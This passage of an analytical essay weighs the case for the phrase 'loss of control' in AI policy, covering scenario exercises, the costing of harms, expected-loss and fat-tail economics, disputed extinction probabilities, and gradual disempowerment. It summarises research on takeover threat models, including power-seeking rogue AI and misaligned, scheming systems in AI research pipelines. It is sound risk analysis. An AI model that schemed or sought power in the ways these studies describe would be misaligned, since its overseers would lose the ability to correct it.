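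The scenario's dates could mislead policymakers. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, points out that the most likely single story is not the same as the typical outcome. A commuter's most likely single journey may be one without delays, but there are so many possible delays that the average journey takes longer. Similarly, the scenario has people losing control at the end of 2027, while the post puts the median at around 2030 or 2031. For this reason, the post predicts that readers will look back on the scenario as too fast.

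The team has run its crisis exercise more than 30 times, with players who have included congressional staffers. The exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. The team starts there because it is the last point in the story that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. People lose control later in the story, so an official interested in loss of control is relying on the part that the team trusts least.

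The story can suggest triggers for policy even though its dates shouldn't be read as deadlines. For example, a government could require companies to report when they have automated most of their own research, and the rule would work equally well whether that happened in 2027 or 2032. A scenario also gives officials something to rehearse. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times with people playing the president's most senior security advisers.

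Scenarios can also describe good outcomes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues that nobody can regulate AI, or even react to it sensibly, without knowing what they are aiming for, and that people currently struggle to picture AI going well. This supports the use of concrete scenarios, but it has little to do with the phrase "loss of control". Somebody who preferred to talk about misalignment could accept everything Kokotajlo and Alexander say in defense of detailed scenarios.

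### What a price leaves out

The main objection to this defence is that demanding concreteness excludes harms spread thinly across many people and years. Critics' best example is Apollo's study. Stix and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. They included extinction, but concede that it is unusually easy to price and that this may have distorted the results slightly in its favour.

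Two of the extinction scenarios show how this happened. Leonard Dung argues that AI is likely to disempower humanity permanently, leaving people unable to determine their own future, and considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment. Joseph Carlsmith describes extinction as one notable route to disempowerment. Stix and colleagues treated both scenarios as extinction, so their graph omits a future that Dung and Carlsmith both allow for, in which people survive but no longer have any say.

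The method does cover some diffuse harms, though. In the $6.32 billion scenario, an AI email assistant makes people more distrustful and more anxious about writing to each other, so slowly that it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues assumed that one more American adult in every hundred would develop an anxiety disorder, and multiplied those 2.74 million people by the average yearly cost of treatment. The calculation is reasonable, but it counts only medical bills and leaves out the widespread loss of trust, which would harm society a good deal more.

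Disempowerment is harder to price because the economy may grow while it happens. In the country that automated its electricity grid, an economist would have recorded a gain every year until parliament tried to change course. Economic cost is a sensible measure of blackouts and pandemics, but by that measure disempowerment could look like a benefit for decades.

Another weakness of the graph is that it uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, because the scenarios contain little information about persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal line, so the graph really has only one dimension. Stix and colleagues believe severity and persistence roughly match in these 12 cases, which is plausible for extinction. But a gradual failure may do little harm in any one year and still be extremely hard to undo, and the graph could not show that difference.

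Defenders can reply that the limits of the study's method do not reflect a judgment about which questions are important. Stix and colleagues call cost an imperfect measure and suggest that others might use health or well-being instead. Their list of future research includes how to quantify disempowerment that stops short of extinction and how to treat scenarios that are severe but not persistent, or the reverse.

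The reply is less convincing about the policy consequences. If governments take Apollo's advice and attach obligations to each grade, a failure with no grade will carry no obligations, regardless of how important the researchers thought it was. Someone will have to go back and fill that gap. Apollo Research's later *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) narrows the focus instead. It maps how companies might lose control of AI systems that they use to do AI research, includes only pathways that the AI carries out without human involvement, and assumes that the system is misaligned and inclined to scheme. That scope is reasonable for one map, but it leaves the gap unfilled.

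Wanting concrete events doesn't have to leave this gap, because a government can set a rule without putting a price on the harm. Governments already regulate some slow and diffuse harms by choosing something to measure. The European Union, for instance, limits the average concentration of fine particles in the air over a year, so a breach is a definite event even though the pollution harms people gradually. A government could do the same for the electricity grid by requiring each company to run its part by hand for one day a year, with its own staff. A company that failed would have to report it, and the regulator could order it to hire and train engineers before automating anything further.

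This duty has an event, a responsible party, a trigger and a power to act, so it is as legible to policymakers as the duty for hospitals. It came from a story about gradual dependence in which no AI resists anyone. The example is consistent with the first three steps of the argument but shows that the fourth does not follow from them. Officials do need someone to turn abstractions into events, and people who study loss of control have begun to do this for blackouts and pandemics. Others could do the same for gradual disempowerment under its own name.

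## The argument that the worst outcomes carry most of the stakes

Governments can't write rules for every scenario at once, so officials have to choose which to address first. One answer is to start with the worst, on the ground that even a small chance of killing everyone outweighs a great deal of minor harm. "Loss of control" then seems a good name for the problem because it draws attention to the worst outcomes. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, says in a statement in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if companies build it without better alignment, and that most people could then die.

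The reasoning behind this defence is older than the phrase "loss of control". Much of it comes from economists and philosophers thinking about climate change, asteroids or nuclear war, and it needs some adapting to fit AI.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Adding up these products for every kind of event gives the total:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

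The example below uses invented probabilities. The price of extinction is the top of the severity scale that Stix and colleagues used.

| Event | How often in a year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI incidents | 1,000 times | $100 million | $100 billion |
| A major disaster | 1% chance | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Human extinction | 0.1% chance | $550 trillion | $550 billion |

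Extinction makes up five-sixths of the total, but it would almost certainly never appear in an official's records of AI damage. In most years, those records would show only the small incidents.

The result depends heavily on the probability of extinction. The expected losses in the other two rows total $110 billion, so extinction outweighs them only if its yearly probability is above 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. At 0.001 per cent, extinction has the smallest expected loss of the three, at $5.5 billion, and the small incidents have the largest.

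The price put on extinction matters just as much. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $11.8 million. Applying that figure to eight billion people would make extinction about 170 times as costly as in the table, and it would outweigh everything else even at a yearly chance of 1 in 800,000. Poorer countries use much lower values, so the figure is probably too high for the whole world, but it shows how much a reasonable-looking price can change the answer.

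Expected loss also doesn't measure how much of the loss a given budget could prevent. Suppose $1 billion could either prevent half of the small incidents or cut the chance of extinction by a thousandth of its current level. The first use would save $50 billion a year and the second about half a billion. A government in that position should deal with the small incidents first, even though extinction makes up most of the expected loss.

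### Outcomes that cannot be undone

Extinction is also irreversible, and some philosophers think this matters more than the number of deaths. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this standard is demanding, because a disaster doesn't meet it if humanity ever recovers, even after many thousands of years. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent.

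The difference matters so much to Ord and Nick Bostrom because of everyone who might live later. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion future lives. If each of them counts as much as a life today, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million people.

Economists have a more modest reason to treat irreversible decisions with special care. In a 1974 paper on the development of wild land, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be worth paying to keep a choice open when people expect to learn something relevant later.

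Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth $100 million. Left as it is, the valley is equally likely to be worth $20 million or, if it contains rare species, $160 million. The average is $90 million, so a government that must decide today should build. But if a survey next year will reveal the valley's value, the government could wait and build only if the valley is worth $20 million. It would then have an even chance of getting $100 million or $160 million, an average of $130 million. Waiting is therefore worth up to $30 million, which economists call the option value. The government would lose much less by building now if it could later drain the valley and get the species back.

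Option value supports caution about AI without requiring anyone to put a value on extinction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's finding that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if the harm it might do is irreversible. This argument holds only if people learn something while they wait and the delay does no irreversible harm of its own. The second condition is hard to meet if AI would lead to new medicines, because some patients will die waiting for them.

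### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

A more mathematical argument concerns the shape of a distribution's tail, where the extreme cases lie. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has a fat one, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average. An analyst can ignore the most extreme cases and still get roughly the right answer when the tail is thin, but this may not work when the tail is fat, because the extreme cases grow in size faster than they become rare.

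Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance about extreme outcomes should make us assign them more probability. Nobody has observed the Earth after 10°C of warming, so we can learn little from past data about how likely such warming is or what it would do. Weitzman used 22 studies to derive what he called an "unbelievably crude" estimate of a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, in about two centuries, if governments acted only gradually.

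Under certain assumptions, this kind of uncertainty makes the expected loss infinite, a result Weitzman named the dismal theorem. Cost-benefit analysis then fails, since no finite cost can outweigh an infinite loss. Weitzman avoided the infinity by putting a limit on how bad the end of civilisation could be, similar to the value governments place on a life. The policy advice depended largely on that limit.

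Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied with a simplified version that makes the assumptions easier to see. Let c be how much people have to consume. Their well-being is c^(1−α)/(1−α), where α is greater than 1 and measures how strongly they dislike risk. This falls towards minus infinity as c approaches zero. The probability of a very low c is roughly proportional to c^k, so a small k means a fat tail. Expected well-being is finite only if

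k + 2 − α > 0.

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the left side is 1 and ordinary analysis works. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, it is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. A fat tail therefore makes the expected loss infinite only if it is very fat or people dislike risk very strongly.

Nordhaus thought it was unrealistic to assume that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact had a million zeros after the decimal point. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much. Nordhaus also observed that the theorem includes no policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect what a government does, however bad they are.

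In a later article, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Nordhaus had already accepted that tail events are sometimes extremely important, and suggested a practical test of whether they are. An engineer writing building rules for an earthquake zone could calculate a safe distance from the fault by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance in any year, then repeat the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent, and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, the tail doesn't matter much. If it changes a lot before it settles, the tail matters but ordinary methods still work. The dismal theorem describes the case in which the distance never settles.

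The same test works on the AI example. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, the expected loss is $110 billion. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 per cent brings in extinction and raises the total to $660 billion. Lowering it further adds nothing, because the example contains no worse event. Extinction therefore accounts for most of the expected loss, but the total is still finite. This makes it more useful to a government, which can compare a finite loss with the cost of preventing it.

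### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley don't think democratic governments should base policy on Bostrom's kind of reasoning. Many voters don't believe it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that did consider it such a loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, perhaps by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies. Shulman and Thornley instead apply the methods that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

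They start from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

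They then price a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It reduces the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. This saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
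4. The benefit may come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7 per cent a year, the highest official rate, leaves $646 billion.

The package therefore pays for itself, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans alive now. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

Most of these inputs are cautious, but the second step is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining thousands of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. They may well be right, but the package costs more than it is worth if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, and no existing data could distinguish a reduction of 0.06 points from one of 0.1 points (1 in 1,000).

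The package also includes very little spending on AI. Of the $320 billion or so that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for biological threats and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. This threshold is even lower, but it is even harder to check whether the spending would meet it.

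Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers AI alone. His starting point is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. At the best division,

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

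where s is the share of income that goes on safety. Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the right side comes to 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of their income.

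The full model gives larger numbers. In the main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 per cent. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The main case gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. The best share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, and rises to 29.5 per cent if people care about one future generation as large as today's population.

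Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too low or money did too little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their main values, the best level falls to zero once the risk is below about 0.3 per cent for the decade, or 0.03 per cent a year. The threshold in the table of invented figures happens to be similar, but it concerns whether extinction outweighs other losses, not whether any spending is worthwhile.

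Jones's inputs for the effectiveness of spending are supported by even less evidence than the input for risk. Jones can take the value of a life from official guidance and the risk from surveys, but there is no study of how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. The results are good evidence that a 1 per cent risk would justify a lot of spending if spending reduced the risk, but they don't show that it does.

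The same economics can also justify taking large risks. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what chance of extinction people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year. If people still value extra consumption highly when they are already rich, the answer is 33 per cent. If its value to them falls faster as they get richer, the answer is 2 per cent or less. But if AI also cured diseases and halved the death rate, even the more cautious group would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because they don't care whether they die of cancer or because of AI.

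Anyone who uses cost-benefit analysis to defend a focus on extinction has to decide whether to count future generations, and either choice causes problems. Leaving them out makes the argument acceptable to more voters but removes much of what makes extinction special, because it then counts as eight billion deaths, which enough cures could offset. Counting future generations restores the difference between a terrible disaster and an irreversible one, but it also brings back the extreme demands that Shulman and Thornley wanted to avoid. A government might compromise, as Jones does by adding a single future generation, but no particular number of generations is the obvious choice.

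### The dispute over extinction probabilities

All these calculations need a probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no available estimate is reliable enough to use. They consider three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution reveal little. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and observations of many small ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

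They argue that a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score on tests of skill. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 per cent. If the true chance of an event is one in a million, this forecaster overestimates it by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show that a flawless forecaster was better.

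Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.04 and 0.005 per cent a year, one above and one below the 0.02 per cent threshold in the example. So an official who trusted the experts would put extinction first, while one who trusted the superforecasters would put it well behind small incidents.

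Later estimates have not settled how likely the worst outcomes are. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 per cent for something like human extinction, or 10 per cent on one wording of the question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity over some five-year period before 2100. The median was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. Axios reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. The same article gave Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent and Elon Musk's as up to 20 per cent.

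| Who | Event | Estimate | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
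| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% |

The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest. Only the superforecasters' figure is below 0.02 per cent, but the panel's two figures support the argument less than they seem to. At the same price per life, an event that killed a tenth of humanity would cost about a tenth as much as extinction, so it would need a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent to outweigh the other losses. Both of the panel's figures are lower than that, although some of the catastrophes the panel had in mind would presumably kill far more people.

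Narayanan and Kapoor would put little weight on any of these numbers. They suspect that the high ones reflect who chooses to study AI risk, and say that if officials must listen to somebody, it should be the superforecasters. The tournament's results have since made that advice harder to justify. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters had underestimated AI much more than the experts had. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did.

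These results don't support the experts' view of extinction either, because accuracy on the early questions had almost no connection with beliefs about long-term risk across all participants. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus had argued that stating probabilities lets people see who makes accurate predictions about AI. That is a good reason to keep forecasting, but so far comparing accuracy has not helped anybody choose between the extinction estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

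A stronger reply is that unreliable estimates may be too low as well as too high. To be sure that extinction should rank below small incidents, an official would have to know that its chance is under 0.02 per cent a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own arguments imply that nobody knows this. They answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof, and that a state should not limit what citizens may do on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example of something governments might restrict on such grounds is the release of open AI models.

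The disagreement is therefore partly about which policies are being discussed. Narayanan and Kapoor favour government measures that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Much of Shulman and Thornley's package meets that test, since they calculate that its pandemic measures would be worthwhile just to make another Covid-19 less likely. Tests of AI systems used in hospitals could meet it too, because they would also catch ordinary faults. A ban on training larger models would not, so anyone proposing one needs an estimate of the risk's probability that holds up against Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism.

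### The value of the future and Pascal's mugging

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He says arguments like Bostrom's greatly overstate the value of preventing extinction, because they leave out the chance that humanity will die out later anyway.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every century. Humanity would then last about ten centuries on average. Halving the risk this century lowers it by 5 percentage points, and 5 per cent of ten centuries is half a century. Now suppose the risk is only 1 per cent per century. Humanity would last about 100 centuries, halving the risk lowers it by half a point, and half a per cent of 100 centuries is again half a century. In general, if each century has value v and risk r, removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

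f × r × (v/r) = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so believing that extinction is likely does not make reducing the risk now more valuable. Even removing all of this century's risk adds no more than the value of one century.

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. If this is an unusually dangerous period and humanity will be much safer afterwards, surviving it could secure a very long future. Thorstad accepts that this would restore most of the value, but he sees little reason to expect such a drop in risk. His objection does not apply to the cost-benefit studies, which give future generations no weight. It weakens the case for treating extinction as incomparably worse than every other disaster, but one century of human life is still worth a great deal.

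Another complaint is that the argument resembles the trick in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for somebody's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. The victim thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until its value, multiplied by its tiny probability, exceeds the value of the wallet. Maximizing expected value then seems to require handing the wallet over. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly compare the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. They think such reasoning has convinced some people that AI should be society's top priority.

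The charge is fair against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, or who multiplies a one-in-a-billion chance by Bostrom's 10 million billion lives. It doesn't apply to the calculations that put a finite price on extinction, because a low enough probability changes their results. Extinction falls to the bottom of the table at 0.001 per cent a year, and the best amount to spend in Jones's model is often nothing. Most of the published estimates are also far higher than the chance of a mugger keeping such a promise.

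But expected loss is little help to officials choosing between particular policies when they don't know how much each would change the risk. A government might reasonably believe that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and still not know whether a new testing laboratory would reduce it by one part in a hundred or one part in a million, or slightly increase it by helping companies to build more powerful systems. If the loss is large enough, almost any guess will make the laboratory look worthwhile, and a rival proposal will look equally good. The government would do better to compare the observable results each would produce, such as how many dangerous faults the laboratory would find that companies had missed.

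### Which outcomes the argument favours

If the argument holds despite these objections, it gives governments a reason to pay special attention to irreversible outcomes, whatever their cause. Jones models extinction simply as a probability, and he mentions both people using AI to design a virus and a superintelligent AI acting on its own. The expert panel also gave a single figure covering every way AI might kill a tenth of humanity.

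Suppose the 0.1 per cent chance of extinction in the example consists of 0.05 per cent from people who use AI to start a pandemic, 0.02 per cent from rogue AI and 0.03 per cent from everything else. Rogue AI then accounts for $110 billion of expected loss and pandemics for $275 billion. An official who accepted the whole argument would have no reason to begin with rogue AI. The same would be true if people were more likely to lose control of their future permanently through gradual change than through rogue AI.

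Loss of control is usually pictured as rogue AI. Even if the worst outcomes carry most of the stakes, a defender of that picture still needs to show that rogue AI is either the most likely path to an irreversible outcome or the easiest one to prevent. Uuk and colleagues said they studied only power-seeking AI because it is harder to recover from than merely unpredictable AI. That reason supports neither claim, because a pandemic that killed everyone would be just as irreversible.

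Uuk and colleagues' findings bear more directly on whether rogue AI is likely. They judge the experimental evidence for loss of control to be "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the danger but has serious limitations, not that the danger is improbable. The systems in these experiments date from mid-2025 or earlier, and none of the 19 studies gives strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. They advise regulators to keep investing in better tests, without dismissing the risk or taking resources away from risks with stronger evidence. A defender could reasonably think that newer systems have made rogue AI the most likely path, but would need evidence about those systems and the other paths to show it.

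## The argument that gradual failures end in irreversible loss of control

Another defence of the phrase doesn't need rogue AI to be the likeliest danger. It accepts that people may lose control slowly, through ordinary business and political decisions, and holds that "loss of control" is a good name for that too. The reasoning goes:

1. People can lose their influence over society little by little, even if no AI system ever rebels.
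2. Beyond some point they cannot get it back.
3. A successful rebellion by rogue AI would leave them in the same position.
4. One name should therefore cover both.

Gruetzemacher uses the name this broadly, and so does *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which includes "gradual loss of control" among its pathways to catastrophe. The case for the first two steps comes mostly from the 2025 paper in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment. They don't take the fourth step, and they contrast their scenario with a "sudden loss of human control".

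### How people could lose influence without a rebellion

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the systems cannot run without them. If a government treats people badly enough, its soldiers may desert and its taxpayers may hide their money, whether or not it holds elections. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI could remove it by doing the work that these systems now need people to do.

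Companies need workers and have to pay them. Workers spend their wages, so companies make money by producing what people want. Suppose AI systems learn to do most jobs better and more cheaply. A company that keeps its staff out of loyalty loses customers to one that doesn't, so even owners who dislike replacing workers do it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with autonomous systems. As wages fall, people buy less, and more of the economy serves companies, governments and the AI systems themselves.

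Culture has depended on people to write songs and preach sermons, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can produce far more material than people can, and can adapt it to each reader's weaknesses. If they also become a large part of the audience, a belief could flourish even if it only harmed people.

States need people's taxes, labour and willingness to fight. Rulers in some oil-rich states can live on oil revenue, so they have less reason to bargain with taxpayers. A government that taxed a few AI companies, ran its offices with AI and policed its streets with drones would need its citizens for almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues describe an efficient state that gives people no real part in running it and has security forces strong enough to prevent a revolution.

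Kulveit and colleagues think people are more likely to lose influence in all three areas together than to use their influence in one to win it back in another. Workers who lose their jobs, for instance, could still vote to tax AI companies and share out the money. But the companies could pay for lobbying and very persuasive advertising, which would affect what voters believed and whom they elected. A friendlier government might then write rules that made the companies richer still. Even if the tax passed, people would depend on payments from a state that needed nothing from them and could cut the payments later.

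This is also why Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be "effectively irreversible", as they write in *Position*, the version published at a machine-learning conference. In the past, people have won back rights by striking, refusing to pay taxes or rebelling. Strikes and tax revolts work by withholding something others need, so people whom nobody needs could not use them. If one country went back to human workers while its rivals did not, it would also fall behind them economically and perhaps militarily. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the extreme case to "cattle in an industrial farm".

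Paul Christiano told a similar story in 2019, in which society gradually comes to pursue whatever AI can easily measure. Kulveit and colleagues add an explanation of why institutions have served people until now. The explanation is plausible and gives a good reason to expect recovery to be difficult, but it is much less informative about how likely people are to let the problem reach that point.

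### Slow changes with a sudden end

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent AI abruptly causes a catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes it to collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Society has survived all this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

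Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but the modern world is far more tightly connected, and Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect damage to spread but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since most economies recovered from Covid-19 within a few years, and connected regions can also help one another. Kasirzadeh's scenario also differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it ends in collapse, while theirs could end with a thriving economy that no longer serves people.

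In Apollo Research's account, Stix and colleagues expect competition to wear down any limits on the permissions that people give to AI systems, until some system has enough ability and access to cause a catastrophe if it goes wrong. They call this a "state of vulnerability" and compare it to sitting on a powder keg.

The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error unrelated to the system's goals. One example is a harmless glitch in some older language models. When a user asked about a certain rare string of characters, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. An equally odd mistake by a system running a country's air defences could start a war.

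Stix and colleagues conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss of control threat forever. Even perfect alignment would not prevent pure malfunctions, and nobody can prove in advance that none will happen. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice", and say that people roll again whenever a system's abilities or permissions change. The chance of eventual disaster depends on the odds of each roll. If each roll has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, 100 rolls have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one, but if each has a one in a million chance, that falls to 1 in 10,000. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the odds but apply the precautionary principle, which is a reason to prepare for a disaster even if it turns out to be improbable. They also think good testing, monitoring and emergency plans might hold off the disaster indefinitely.

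### How long "eventually" might be

A simple model helps to show what it would take for slow failures to end in permanent loss. Suppose a society is always in one of three states. People have full control, or they have degraded control that they could still restore, or they have lost control for good. Each year:

- a society with full control has a chance s of slipping into the degraded state;
- a society with degraded control has a chance r of recovering;
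- a society with degraded control has a chance q of losing it permanently.

If s and q are above zero and never change, permanent loss is certain in the long run, however good people are at recovering. Starting from full control, the average number of years until it happens is

(q + r)/(qs) + 1/q.

The first term is the time spent with full control. Each slip into the degraded state ends in permanent loss with probability q/(q + r), so on average there are (q + r)/q slips, each preceded by 1/s years of full control. The second term is the total time spent in the degraded state.

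The rates below are invented. In every row, s is 0.1 and q is 0.02.

| Yearly chance of recovery (r) | Average time to permanent loss | Chance of permanent loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160 years | 26% |
| 0.02 | 70 years | 49% |
| 0 | 60 years | 55% |

Permanent loss is eventually certain in all three rows, but a government would reasonably treat the first very differently from the third. The certainty is also less alarming than it sounds, because it follows from assuming that the rates stay constant. A devastating asteroid strike is also certain eventually if its yearly chance never changes. If the society in the first row discovered after 50 years how to prevent permanent loss altogether, its total chance of suffering it would be 26 per cent. The rates may also be higher if AI changes society quickly. Tripling all three rates in the first row shortens the average time to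 permanent loss from 160 years to 53.

Defenders need evidence about the rates at which control degrades, is lost and, especially, is recovered, not just the claim that control could degrade and might then be lost.

### Whether dependence makes recovery harder

The table assumes that r stays constant while control is degraded, but it may fall as people come to depend more on AI. The country that automated its electricity grid could still order a shutdown, but had no workable alternative to the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that what matters in such cases is whether people can reverse the decision in practice, and that backup systems, experienced staff and rehearsed procedures all make reversal easier.

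*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects some evidence on how people lose skills when they use AI. After 19 experienced doctors had used AI for 12 weeks to help them find growths in the bowel, their detection rate without it was 21 per cent lower. Students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than others on a later exam without it, but students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did not.

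Park and colleagues put this into a model. Let H be people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Skill then changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part of the equation is learning and the second is forgetting, and α and β set their speeds. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already know something. The small number ε, usually 0.01, stands for what they could relearn from nothing through education or training. In a second equation, people delegate more whenever AI is better than they are.

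In the model, full delegation is a trap because people who get no practice stay worse than the AI and continue to delegate. Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for a decade might need centuries of practice to recover, but their equation gives weaker support for this than they suggest. If people stop delegating completely, they learn very slowly at first but speed up as their skill returns. Going from no skill to half of full skill takes about 4.6/α, compared with 2.1/α for people who had kept a tenth of their skill. Whether that means years or centuries depends on α, but losing the last tenth only roughly doubles the time. Similarly, when Park and colleagues reduced ε from 0.25 to 0.01 in their own test, recovery took less than three times as long.

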